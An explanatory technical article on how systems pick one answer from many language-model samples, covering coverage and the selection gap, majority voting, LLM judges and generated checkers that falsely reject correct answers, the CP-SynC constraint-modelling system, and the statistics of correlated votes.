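# Selecting among language-model answers by critique and majority vote, and the risk that faulty checkers reject correct ones

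## Choosing one answer from many when no answer key exists

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Engineers use this variation by giving a model the same problem several times and returning whichever answer looks best. Each complete answer is a *candidate*, which may be a computer program, a proof, a timetable or a single number with the working behind it. A researcher testing such a system has an answer key and can mark every candidate afterwards, but the system must choose using only the problem statement, the candidates and whatever evidence it can gather about them.

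Methods for this last step range from counting identical answers to having several model calls criticise the candidates and vote, often with the help of test programs also written by a language model. All of these methods sometimes accept a wrong answer and sometimes reject a right one. The second error is easy to overlook because the user never sees the rejected answers.

### Coverage and the selection gap

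If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1, this is about 65% with ten attempts and 99% with 44.

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by drawing up to 10,000 candidates per problem, marking each one, and computing the chance that k of them picked at random would include a correct one. If c of the N candidates are correct, that chance is 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over all problems is the coverage at k, often written as pass@k.

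The formula has to be applied to each problem before averaging, because problems differ in difficulty. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Two attempts then cover half the problems, but putting the average p of 1/2 into the formula gives 3/4. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found the same effect in real samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, solves problems from MATH (a collection of mathematics problems with short final answers) 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. Ten attempts actually covered 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample.

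Coverage is the upper limit on accuracy. The user receives one answer, which is correct only if a correct candidate exists and the system picks it, so accuracy equals coverage multiplied by the chance of picking a correct candidate when there is one. The *selection gap* is coverage minus accuracy, which is the share of problems where the model produced a correct candidate but the system picked a wrong one. *CP-SynC* (Song and Cohen, 2026) calls this the oracle gap, where an oracle is an imaginary selector that always recognises a correct candidate.

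The gap can reach about 55 percentage points. With thousands of samples for each MATH problem, Iyengar puts coverage at 98%, while a majority vote over the same samples stays near 43%. Brown and colleagues released these samples in 2024 and had already found the same pattern. In their analysis, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44% between 100 and 10,000 samples. They tried selecting answers by majority vote, with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

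Taking more samples does not help a majority vote find a correct answer that the model rarely produces. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 5% of the time. In 10,000 samples, there will be about 100 correct answers and about 500 copies of the wrong one. The correct answer is among the samples, but it loses the vote, and more sampling makes that loss more certain.

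The coverage figure can overstate the model's ability, because with 10,000 tries at a question whose answer is a small number, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and judged over 90% of it sound. Of the 15 answers they read from the hardest problems, those the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 rested on sound reasoning, one did not, and three belonged to a problem whose official answer was itself wrong. Most of these answers were therefore sound solutions that a better selector could find. The check did not cover MATH, though, and a few of the last percentage points of that 98% may well be guesses.

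Newer models also sometimes produce a correct answer but fail to choose it. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several current low-cost models, which wrote three candidates per task and then chose among them. GLM-5 produced a correct program for 88 of 100 programming tasks but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the 33 lost cases, the choosing step returned no valid choice, which is more a technical failure than an error of judgment. Keeping the first non-empty candidate in those cases raised the total to 78. On 60 mathematics problems, Qwen3-Next produced a correct candidate for 38 and submitted a correct one for 30. In all eight lost cases, it chose a wrong candidate.

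### Ways of choosing

The simplest method is to count identical answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled many lines of reasoning for each question and returned the most common final answer. They supposed that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It needs no training or extra model, but it can fail when many samples share the same wrong answer, as the MATH samples show.

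A system can also use a *judge*, any language model that gives a verdict on a candidate. The judge may decide whether a single candidate is right, or compare several and pick the best. It may explain its verdict in a *critique*, a written assessment of the candidate against the problem statement. A judge can prefer an answer that occurs only once, which a count cannot do, but the system's choice then depends on what that judge fails to notice.

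The system can also run a *checker*, a program that tests a candidate's output against the requirements. Some fields have very good checkers. The proof assistant Lean verifies formal proofs mechanically, and many programming tasks come with a few worked examples on which to try the code. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, choosing among GLM-5's programs by the number of such examples passed gave 87 correct submissions out of a possible 88. For most problems nobody has written a checker, so a language model writes one from the problem statement, which it can misread just as the model that wrote the candidates can. The damage a faulty checker does depends on how the system uses its result. A checker used as a *hard gate* removes any candidate that fails, while one used as a *soft gate* only provides evidence to whatever makes the final choice.

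In the most elaborate arrangement, used in Song and Cohen's system CP-SynC, several *selection agents* critique the candidates and vote. Each agent is a model call that reads all the candidates and the evidence on them, writes its critiques, and votes for one candidate or for none. The votes do not depend on two candidates having produced the same output, which matters a good deal in the field CP-SynC was built for.

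### Constraint models and the trouble with counting

That field is constraint programming. A *constraint model* is a formal statement of a problem's unknowns, the values each may take, the rules they must obey together and, where there is one, a quantity to maximize or minimize. A separate program, the solver, searches for a solution, so the person writing the model does not have to specify how to find one. *CP-Bench* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) describes translating a problem from words into such a model as the bottleneck that keeps non-experts away from these tools, which is why there is interest in having language models do it.

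The N-Queens puzzle is the usual small example. Place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another, which means that no two share a row, a column or a diagonal. In MiniZinc, a widely used language for constraint models, it takes a few lines:

```
include "globals.mzn";
int: n;
array[1..n] of var 1..n: col;   % col[r]: column of the queen in row r
constraint all_different(col);
constraint all_different([col[r] + r | r in 1..n]);
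constraint all_different([col[r] - r | r in 1..n]);
solve satisfy;
```

The array gives each row exactly one queen, so a separate row constraint is unnecessary. The constraint on `col` keeps the columns distinct. Two queens share a diagonal when their row and column numbers have the same sum or the same difference, and the other two constraints forbid both cases. Here the candidate is the whole constraint model, and its output is the arrangement the solver finds.

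On a 4 × 4 board the puzzle has two solutions. The queens' columns, row by row, are 2, 4, 1, 3 in one and 3, 1, 4, 2 in its mirror image. Suppose a language model has written four candidates. Two are correct but state the rules differently, and the solver happens to find a different solution for each. The other two omit the diagonal rule, and for both the solver returns 1, 2, 3, 4, which puts all the queens on one diagonal. Counting identical outputs gives this wrong arrangement two votes and each correct one a single vote. On the ordinary 8 × 8 board, correct candidates can split over 92 solutions.

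Programs may also report the same solution in different formats, such as a list of columns or a grid of zeros and ones. Song and Cohen fix an output format for each problem and convert every solution to it, so that identical solutions match. This doesn't help when solutions are different but equally good. If the problem has a quantity to optimise, one could count votes for the reported optimal value, since all the best solutions share it, but a puzzle like N-Queens has no such value.

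Counting can still help. Michailidis and colleagues had language models write ten constraint models per problem, ran them all, and kept the first constraint model that produced the most frequent solution. Accuracy rose for every language model they tried, often by about 10%. Presumably many of their problems have a single solution, or one that the solver tends to reach first.

Majority voting helps little when candidates rarely agree. *GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about data tables, where each candidate is a program whose result is another table. In 63.9% of its 263 selection decisions, no two candidates gave equivalent results. Voting picked a correct candidate in 63.1% of decisions and random choice did so in 62.9%, a difference well within chance. Judges that compared the candidates and their code reached 66.9%, while coverage, the share of decisions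 with at least one correct candidate, was 77.6%. The judges' gain over voting was modest and required extra model calls, but it came from the same candidates. Voting also always returns one of the candidates, so it cannot answer "none of these" when all of them are wrong.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A verdict on a single candidate can go wrong in two ways.

| | Judge or checker accepts | Judge or checker rejects |
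|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | right verdict | **false rejection** |
| **Candidate is wrong** | **false acceptance** | right verdict |

The false-rejection rate is the share of *correct* candidates that the judge or checker rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of *wrong* candidates that it accepts. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of error. If 90% of the candidates are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate even though it accepts every wrong candidate.

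The final judge in *GRACE* erred heavily towards acceptance. In 204 decisions at least one candidate was correct, and the judge rejected the whole set in only 11 of them. In the other 59 every candidate was wrong, yet it accepted one in 53. Other judges err the opposite way, and the harm from a false rejection then depends on how many candidates were correct. Rejecting one correct candidate hardly matters if six of ten are correct, but if it was the only one, the problem goes unsolved and the sampling that went into finding it is wasted.

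Checkers not produced by a language model also reject correct answers. CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, includes test cases and solutions known to be correct. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests on those solutions, at least one solution failed for 35 of the 122 problems they could check. Some tests accept only one output where the problem statement allows several, as with N-Queens. Others use inputs that the statement rules out.

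Papers differ on whether wrongly rejecting correct code is a "false negative" or a "false positive", because the terms depend on what a test is looking for. Iyengar treats the verifier as looking for correct answers, so a "false positive" is a wrong candidate that gets through. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) follows the same convention and uses "false negative" for correct code that a model rejects. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study of bug-finding tools at the Chinese company Tencent, treats the tool as looking for bugs, so a "false positive" is an alarm about code that doesn't have the reported bug. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by using "false rejection" and "false acceptance".

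## CP-SynC, a system that generates, checks, critiques and votes

CP-SynC takes a problem statement in words, a description of the input data and the desired output format, and produces a constraint model in MiniZinc. Song and Cohen designed it on the assumption that any language-model call may be wrong, whether it writes a constraint model, tests one or judges one, so the system uses three agents for each task. Three modeling agents each write a candidate and repair it, three validation agents each write a checker, and three selection agents critique the surviving candidates and vote. All nine agents use the same language model, with a different prompt for each role.

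By default, Song and Cohen use K = 3 agents in each role and allow up to r = 4 repairs per candidate and R = 1 restart.

### Writing the candidates

A modeling agent gets the problem statement, the output format, and the name and meaning of each input parameter, but not the input values, which MiniZinc loads from a separate file. The prompt also contains one solved example, N-Queens. Song and Cohen later test the system on 100 problems that include N-Queens, so the prompt contains the answer to one test problem, which can raise the system's score by at most one point.

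The agent writes only the constraint model. Once the solver has found a solution, another call writes a short Python function that converts the solver's variables into the required format. This separation comes from an earlier system by the same researchers. *Do LLMs Understand Constraint Programming?* (Song and Cohen, 2025) compared it with asking for the constraint model and the formatted output together. With GPT-4o writing MiniZinc, the constraint models were correct about equally often (67% when separated, 69% together). But separating the tasks raised the share of outputs in the right format from 63% to 79%, and the share of candidates that were right on both counts from 55% to 67%.

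Three agents with identical prompts and no randomness would tend to write the same thing, so Song and Cohen vary either the sampling or the problem statement. For two of the five language models they tested, Qwen3-Next and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they set the temperature to 0.7, which makes the choice of each piece of text partly random. For GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4, they vary the problem statement. One agent in each role works from the original, one from a version rewritten by a language model, and one from a version with an added modeling plan that breaks the job into a sequence of smaller tasks.

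The prompt for the rewriting step asks the language model to look for logical gaps or missing information and to supplement the statement from its own expertise. This can make an implicit rule explicit, but it can also add a rule the user never wanted. Because all three roles use the varied statements, an invented rule could end up in a candidate, a checker and the instructions of one voter.

Rewording a problem can change what a language model produces. In 2025 experiments, Song and Cohen had another language model paraphrase 30 problems without changing their meaning. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy in MiniZinc fell from 70% to 58%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 66% to 65%. Varying the problem statement probably produces more diverse candidates with some models than with others.

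### Writing the checkers

The validation agents work from the problem statement and the input and output descriptions, and never see a candidate. A checker written with a candidate in view could easily copy its misreading of the problem. Each agent writes a Python function that takes the input data and a proposed solution, tests every requirement it finds in the statement, and raises an error naming the requirement that the solution breaks. For N-Queens, such a function might look like this:

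```
from itertools import combinations

def check(data, answer):
    placed = enumerate(answer["queens"], start=1)   # (row, column) pairs
    for (r1, c1), (r2, c2) in combinations(placed, 2):
        if c1 == c2:
            raise ValueError(f"Rows {r1} and {r2} share a column")
        if abs(c1 - c2) == r2 - r1:
            raise ValueError(f"Rows {r1} and {r2} share a diagonal")
```

The candidates that omit the diagonal rule produce the arrangement 1, 2, 3, 4. The function stops at the first two rows of this arrangement and reports a shared diagonal.

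Checking a solution is usually easier to program than writing the constraint model, since the checker doesn't have to search for a solution. But the checker tests only the solution it is given. If a candidate model omits the diagonal rule and the solver happens to return 2, 4, 1, 3, which satisfies that rule anyway, the checker accepts it, and the omission goes unnoticed unless something reads the code.

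### Four checks and a repair loop

Each candidate goes through four checks in a fixed order.

| Check | What the candidate needs to pass | What the modeling agent gets if it fails | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | MiniZinc runs the code without an error | the error message | hard |
| Solver status | the solver finds a solution | notice that the problem came out unsatisfiable | hard |
| Output format | the converted solution has the required variables and types | a description of the mismatch | hard |
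| Semantic check | a majority of the checkers accept the solution | the feedback from the checkers | soft |

When a candidate fails a check, its modeling agent explains the likely cause in a sentence and writes a revision, up to four times. Every revision goes back to the syntax check, whichever check the previous version failed, because adding a missing rule can also break the code.

When the solver finds no solution, the candidate is hard to repair. Its constraints may be too strict, but the easiest way to pass the check is to delete constraints until a solution appears. The repair prompt instructs the agent to assume that the input data are valid and not to drop any required constraint on the grounds that the candidate is too restrictive. The 2025 system gave up when the solver found no solution.

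The agent may refuse to repair a candidate that fails the semantic check. The prompt includes a warning that a language model wrote the checkers and that they may be flawed, and an instruction to revise the candidate only if the failures clearly point to a mistake in it. If the agent attributes the failure to the checker, it answers "reject" with its reason and leaves the candidate unchanged. The candidate remains eligible for selection, with the failed check recorded.

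Suppose that two of the three N-Queens checkers number the columns from 0 while the output format numbers them from 1. Both will report that column 4 lies off a 4 × 4 board. Every correct arrangement has a queen in column 4, so every correct candidate fails the semantic check by two votes to one. If failing the check automatically eliminated a candidate, the system would discard every correct one. In CP-SynC, the modeling agent can dismiss the complaint after comparing it with the output format. Checkers make mistakes often enough for this to matter. In Song and Cohen's tests, 15% to 26% of the checkers, depending on the language model, rejected a solution known to be correct.

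The agent can also get this decision wrong, either by rejecting a justified complaint or by accepting a mistaken one and making a correct candidate wrong. A soft gate prevents a checker from removing a candidate directly, but bad feedback can still change the candidate before the vote.

Most failures in the tests occurred at the start of this sequence. Across the five language models, syntax errors were the most common and format errors the least common. Gemini had the most syntax errors and relatively few solver or semantic failures. Song and Cohen think those later failures were probably few because many of Gemini's candidates used up their repairs before reaching the solver and semantic checks.

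### Critique and vote

Each selection agent receives the problem statement, the code of all surviving candidates and all checkers, and the result of each checker on each candidate. Having the code lets the agent look for corner cases that the checkers miss, such as a candidate that omits the diagonal rule but happens to produce a valid solution. When a checker reports a failure, the agent can also read the checker's code and decide whether the failure is real.

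The prompt tells the agent to first inspect each candidate for errors in meaning, such as variables with unreasonable ranges, wrong indexing, or constraints that don't match the problem statement. The agent then reviews the checker results. It should ignore a reported failure if it believes that the candidate is correct and the checker's logic is wrong, or if the checker crashed. It must also not assume a requirement that appears in a checker but not in the problem statement. This instruction addresses cases where a correct candidate fails a check because it breaks a rule that a validation agent invented. Finally, the agent considers the solutions themselves and picks the candidate that best fits the statement. If several seem correct, it should prefer the most precise, complete and efficient one.

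The agent's answer has two fields. The first is a reason, in fewer than five sentences, covering the defects of the candidates it didn't choose and the merits of the one it did. The second is the number of the chosen candidate, or −1 if all of them are flawed. The reason comes first so that the agent critiques the candidates before voting. Otherwise, the vote could be a quick guess that the agent then justifies. The prompt doesn't include the other agents' critiques, so the three don't debate.

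A candidate wins if at least two of the three agents vote for it. Song and Cohen say they broke ties by first occurrence in the configurations they tested, including the full system. If all three agents choose differently, the option that comes first therefore wins. This means a wrong candidate can win even when two agents choose correctly, if they pick different correct candidates and the wrong one comes first. Agents vote for numbered candidates, not groups of equivalent ones, so correct candidates can compete with each other, much as they do when the system counts solutions.

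If the agents vote for "none", CP-SynC starts again with new candidates, by default only once. If the second round also ends without a choice, it returns a random candidate from those that passed the hard gates. The user can therefore receive a constraint model that the selection agents have just judged to be flawed, because a vote for none doesn't let the system report that it has no good answer. This is sensible for a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one, but someone using the system for a hospital rota would probably want to know that the agents had rejected every candidate.

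### Why the system starts again

A restart can add 21 model calls, bringing the total to 42. Each round can take 21: 15 to write and repair three candidates, three to write checkers and three to vote. These counts leave out the calls that write format converters and alternative problem statements. The system could instead use the restart's calls to make more repairs to the first set of candidates.

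Song and Cohen tested this choice by giving a single line of work a budget of 64 calls. In one version, the modeling agent spent the budget repairing one candidate. In the other, it discarded a candidate after four unsuccessful repairs and wrote a new one, up to 12 times. With Gemini, repairing a single candidate raised accuracy to about 52%, and repairs beyond the eighth added little. With restarts, accuracy passed 52% by the second restart and levelled off around 66% after eight. Qwen3-Next gained much less. It reached about 76% with four repairs and needed at least four restarts to match that.

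The researchers attribute the difference to what they call refinement inertia. A language model that has chosen a wrong formulation tends to repeat the mistake when it revises its own code, because the earlier attempt is part of its input. A restart removes that influence. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a weak model needs more independent tries to produce a correct candidate. The modest gain for Qwen3-Next suggests that the default of one restart is reasonable for a language model that usually succeeds early, but slightly too low for one like Gemini.

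### How Song and Cohen tested correctness

The benchmark has 100 problems, a mixture of industrial applications, academic problems and puzzles. The first 30 come from CPEval, a collection that Song and Cohen built from CSPLib, a public library of constraint problems, for their 2025 system. The other 70 come from CSPLib and from a public repository of constraint models written with the Python library PyCSP3.

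Two correct constraint models can look different, so the test checks a candidate model's solution rather than its code. For each problem, Song and Cohen have a *reference model*, a constraint model they have vetted. They convert the candidate's solution into values for the reference model's variables and add those values as extra constraints. If the solver still finds a solution to the reference model, the candidate's solution satisfies all of the reference model's original constraints.

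Optimization problems need a second step. Suppose that C stands for the constraints of the reference model, f for the quantity to minimize, and z for the value that the candidate's solution achieves. The solution is optimal if

```
C together with f(x) < z   has no solution
```

because any solution to this combined problem would be strictly better. For a quantity to maximize, the inequality points the other way. The score for a problem is 1 if the solution passes and 0 otherwise, and a system's accuracy is the average over the 100 problems. Song and Cohen ran each system three times and averaged again.

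The quality of the reference models is essential because they can also cause false rejections. Constraint programmers often add a *symmetry-breaking constraint*, which excludes mirror images and other equivalent solutions to save the solver time. In the 4 × 4 queens puzzle, requiring the first queen to be in the left half of the board would leave only 2, 4, 1, 3. This is harmless when solving the puzzle, but a reference model with that constraint would mark 3, 1, 4, 2 as wrong. Song and Cohen removed such constraints from their reference models, along with others that the problem statements did not imply. Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns (2025), in *DCP-Bench-Open*, had to make similar corrections when they enlarged the CP-Bench collection from 101 problems to 164.

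Other checks support the scoring method. Song and Cohen report that, on the problems shared with CPEval, the new test agreed almost perfectly with CPEval's human-written unit tests. Those unit tests had agreed almost completely with a manual inspection of GPT-4o's constraint models.

Like the checkers, the test examines only one solution for each problem, on one set of input data, so a candidate that omits a rule can pass if its solution happens to obey that rule anyway. Michailidis and colleagues tested constraint models on 23 problems for which they had several data sets. With GPT-5.1, 78.3% of the constraint models solved the data set shown in the prompt, but only 60.9% solved all the sets. Part of that drop probably comes from code that copied details of the example, which is less likely in CP-SynC because its modeling agents don't see the data. A missing rule could still go undetected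 in either benchmark, so the accuracies are best read as success on the given input.

Song and Cohen also chose problems that the reference model can solve within 30 seconds, and they stopped each solver call at that limit. A correct constraint model can therefore fail if the solver needs more time to solve it. The benchmark results are weak evidence of performance on problems as large as those of a big factory or airline.

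### Accuracy against two baselines

One comparison system is the *Two-Step* method from Song and Cohen's 2025 paper. It writes a single candidate, repairs syntax and format errors up to three times, and converts the solution in a separate step. It does not test whether the solution satisfies the problem statement.

The other is the strongest method from the CP-Bench study. It starts with the vote over ten candidates' solutions described in the previous section. The same language model then reviews the winning candidate, using the problem statement and the candidate's output, and either accepts or rewrites it, for up to ten rounds. The critique comes after the vote and covers only the winner, so if the vote discards the only correct candidate, the model never reviews it.

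| Language model | Two-Step | CP-Bench method | CP-SynC | Gain over CP-Bench method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0% | 56.7% | 77.7% | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 65.3% | 78.0% | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.7% | 84.3% | 86.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 59.7% | 68.0% | 82.3% | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19.0% | 48.3% | 67.0% | 18.7 |

CP-SynC scored highest with every language model. For four of the five, the gain is too large to be explained by chance on 100 problems. The gain with Claude Sonnet 4 was two points, or two problems, which could easily be chance. That model already wrote good MiniZinc, so the rest of the system had less to fix.

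The table compares whole systems. Unlike the CP-Bench method, CP-SynC repairs each candidate before choosing, uses checkers, varies the prompts, and can start again. It can also use up to 42 calls, compared with roughly 20 for the CP-Bench method, although many problems will need far fewer than either limit. The selection agents therefore don't account for all of the gains. With Qwen3-Next, for instance, three repaired candidates and a plain count of solutions reached 78.0%, most of the way from 68.0% to 82.3%.

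Repair can also hide errors. Michailidis and colleagues tried a single round of review on constraint models that Kimi K2, an open-weight language model, had written with the Python library CPMpy. The number with errors that a program could detect, such as crashes, fell from 37 to 16, but the number that ran and gave a wrong answer or found no solution rose from 17 to 31. Total failures fell from 54 to 47, so most of the apparent improvement came from obvious failures becoming less obvious. A system that repairs code until it runs therefore has more need of a good selector afterwards.

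The five language models in the table range in date from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to a September 2025 preview of Gemini. Current models are much stronger at programming, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that CP-SynC may add less when the language model already performs better on its own. Syntax errors, the most common failure in these tests, should also be rarer now.

The choice of MiniZinc may itself have left more room for improvement. Michailidis and colleagues applied the CP-Bench method to their enlarged collection with GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, and reached 73.2% in MiniZinc but 90.2% in CPMpy. They think the model did better in CPMpy because language models have been trained on far more Python than MiniZinc, and because CPMpy offers convenient ways to express constraints. Familiarity with Python can't fully explain the difference, though, because most of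 the language models in Song and Cohen's 2025 tests did better in MiniZinc than in PyCSP3, which is also a Python library.

### CP-Agent, a relative without a vote

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) uses a single agent instead of a panel. It gives the agent a Python session, a few tools for handling files, and a prompt about constraint modeling with CPMpy. The agent repeatedly reasons about the problem, runs some code, reads the result and decides what to do next. The session keeps its variables between steps, so the agent can test a small piece of the constraint model before it builds the rest.

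One of Szeider's examples is a puzzle in which letters stand for digits in the sum of two 20-digit numbers. CP-Agent first treated each number as one large integer, but the solver could not represent integers of that size and returned an error. The agent then rewrote the constraint model to add column by column and carry digits, and solved the puzzle. CP-SynC's repair loop also feeds errors back to the language model, but it puts each complete candidate through a fixed series of checks, whereas CP-Agent can decide what to run and when.

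Szeider's prompt also requires the agent to write a checker, which is new Python code, separate from the constraint model, that tests the solution against the original rules and recomputes the objective for optimization problems. This checker is less independent than those in CP-SynC, because the agent that writes it also wrote the candidate and can see all its earlier reasoning. If the agent misread a rule the first time, it may well repeat the mistake in the test.

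CP-Agent solved all 101 problems in CP-Bench with a Claude Sonnet model. Szeider had first specified the output format of every problem more exactly and added a clarifying line to two problem statements. When six language models from four companies each tried ten of the problems three times, success rates ranged from 80% to 100%. Most failures were on a basketball timetabling problem with nine kinds of constraint.

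Song and Cohen left CP-Agent out of their comparison because it doesn't write MiniZinc. CP-Agent's perfect score and CP-SynC's 86.3% come from different problems, modeling languages and versions of Claude, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. But CP-Agent, a single agent that could run its own tests, solved every problem in a collection on which the CP-Bench method had reached about 70%, and it did so without choosing among multiple candidates.

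## What a majority vote removes and what it amplifies

CP-SynC takes three votes because, as Song and Cohen explain, a single selection agent is noisy. Whether three votes are better than one depends on each judge's accuracy and on whether the judges make mistakes on the same cases.

### Independent judges

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the simplest case in 1785. Several judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

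```
P3 = p^3 + 3 p^2 (1 − p)
```

For p = 0.7 this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Subtracting p shows what the two extra judges add:

```
P3 − p = p (1 − p) (2p − 1)
```

When p is below one half, the last factor is negative and the vote is less accurate than a single judge. Larger panels are even less accurate.

| Accuracy of each judge | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
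| 70% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| 40% | 40.0% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 26.7% |

The p in these formulas is the chance of a correct verdict on a particular question, and a judge's average accuracy can be a poor estimate of it. Suppose judges are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. A majority of three is then right on 99.3% of the easy questions and 42.5% of the hard ones. That averages 70.9%, compared with 78.4% if the judges were right 70% of the time on every question. With nine judges the average drops to about 69%, and with a very large panel it approaches 50%, because the panel gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong.

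### Several candidates and a vote for none

With more than two options, a correct candidate can win with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any other candidate (a plurality). If each judge picks the only correct candidate 40% of the time and each of three wrong ones 20% of the time, a large panel almost always chooses correctly. A panel of three does so 44.8% of the time if the system breaks ties at random.

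The correct candidate must attract more of the judges' votes than the most popular wrong one. Otherwise, a larger panel only makes the wrong choice more certain. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives this condition for counting identical answers, and it applies equally to judges' votes.

Two correct candidates can also split the vote. Suppose every judge votes for each correct candidate 30% of the time and for a wrong one 40% of the time. A single judge is right 60% of the time, but three judges with random tie-breaking are right only 57.6% of the time. A large panel would almost always return the wrong candidate, even though most votes went to correct ones.

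Letting judges vote for "none" adds an option that is right only when every candidate is wrong. A majority vote exaggerates the judges' tendency to choose or avoid that option. The final judge in *GRACE*, the study of questions about data tables, rejected about 10% of the sets with no correct candidate and 5% of the others. If three independent judges had those rates on every set, a majority would reject only about 3% and 1%. If each judge instead rejected good sets more than half the time, a majority would reject even more of them.

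### Random error and shared error

A judge makes a *random error* when a second call with the same input could easily give the right verdict. Judges make a *shared error* when they all misread the same thing, as when every judge takes "at most three night shifts in a row" to mean three in a week. More votes help with random errors because the mistakes fall on different calls, but they only make the wrong verdict look better supported when the error is shared.

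Random error is common when the options are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most frequent one. Each model was perfectly consistent on about 30% of the tasks, but on 28% of them more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its usual one. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between calls, so the rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, and the order may have caused some of the changes.

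Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make the model pick the most likely text every time, reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at that setting. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten pairs, two runs on the same pair gave different verdicts about a third of the time.

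Voting can turn this instability into a gain in accuracy. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the majority of three runs of one judge agreed with human ratings more often than a single run did on average. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, the majority even beat the best of the three runs. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 calls was enough, on average, to match the verdict of all 50 calls with 95% probability, but the verdict a judge usually reaches may still be wrong.

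### Counting effective votes

The overlap between two judges' errors can be measured with a correlation. Write down 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and 0 for each it gets right. The correlation φ (phi) between two such records is

```
φ = (b − e1 e2) / sqrt( e1 (1 − e1) e2 (1 − e2) )
```

where e1 and e2 are the two error rates and b is the share of items that both judges get wrong. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who err on exactly the same items. Two independent judges who are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9%. If φ is 0.391, they are both wrong on about 17%.

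Averaging k independent votes divides the variance, a measure of random scatter, by k. If the votes are correlated, with φ now standing for the average over all pairs of judges, the variance falls only by a factor of

```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) φ)
```

The statistician Leslie Kish used this formula for surveys in which people from the same neighbourhood give similar answers. With φ = 0.391, three judges count as 3 / 1.782 = 1.68 independent ones, and nine judges count as 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Adding more judges can never raise this count above 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

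A panel worth 2.18 votes isn't necessarily as accurate as two independent judges, because accuracy also depends on how the errors are spread across items. A common assumption is that each item has its own chance of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve between 0 and 1). Under that assumption, a majority vote of three judges who are each 70% accurate is correct 72.2% of the time when φ is 0.391, compared with 78.4% if the judges were independent.

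### Repeated calls to one model

The lowest counts come from asking the same model several times, which is the closest case to CP-SynC's three voters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this with models from the Qwen3 and MiniMax families at a temperature of 0.7, which CP-SynC also uses for two of its five language models. The models picked the better of two answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges.

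The correlation between errors was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By Kish's formula, three calls to a Qwen3 model are equivalent to 1.02 to 1.04 independent votes, and three calls to a MiniMax model to 1.24 to 1.29. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of the comparisons with one call, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight comparisons out of 419.

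The beta distribution explains why so little changed. When the correlation is near 1, the judge's chance of a correct verdict is close to 0 or 1 on almost every item, so it repeats the same verdict whether it is right or wrong. Predictions based on the beta distribution typically missed the actual accuracy of the LLMBar votes by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence missed by 7.8. This comparison somewhat favors the beta distribution, because its correlation was estimated from the same votes it was predicting.

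Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that repetition helped more on longer material. Their judges read research reports or long records of a programming agent's work and decided whether each met a stated requirement. Taking a majority vote over one judge's repeated decisions helped modestly on the reports and more on the programming records, where a judge has more places to overlook something. Most of the gain came with the first three to five votes.

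Three votes from one model are therefore a reasonable way to remove random error, and 20 votes would probably add little. Correcting the remaining errors requires a different source of information. CP-SynC gives some of its voters a reworded problem statement, which might help if the wording causes the misreading. Using different models is a more common solution.
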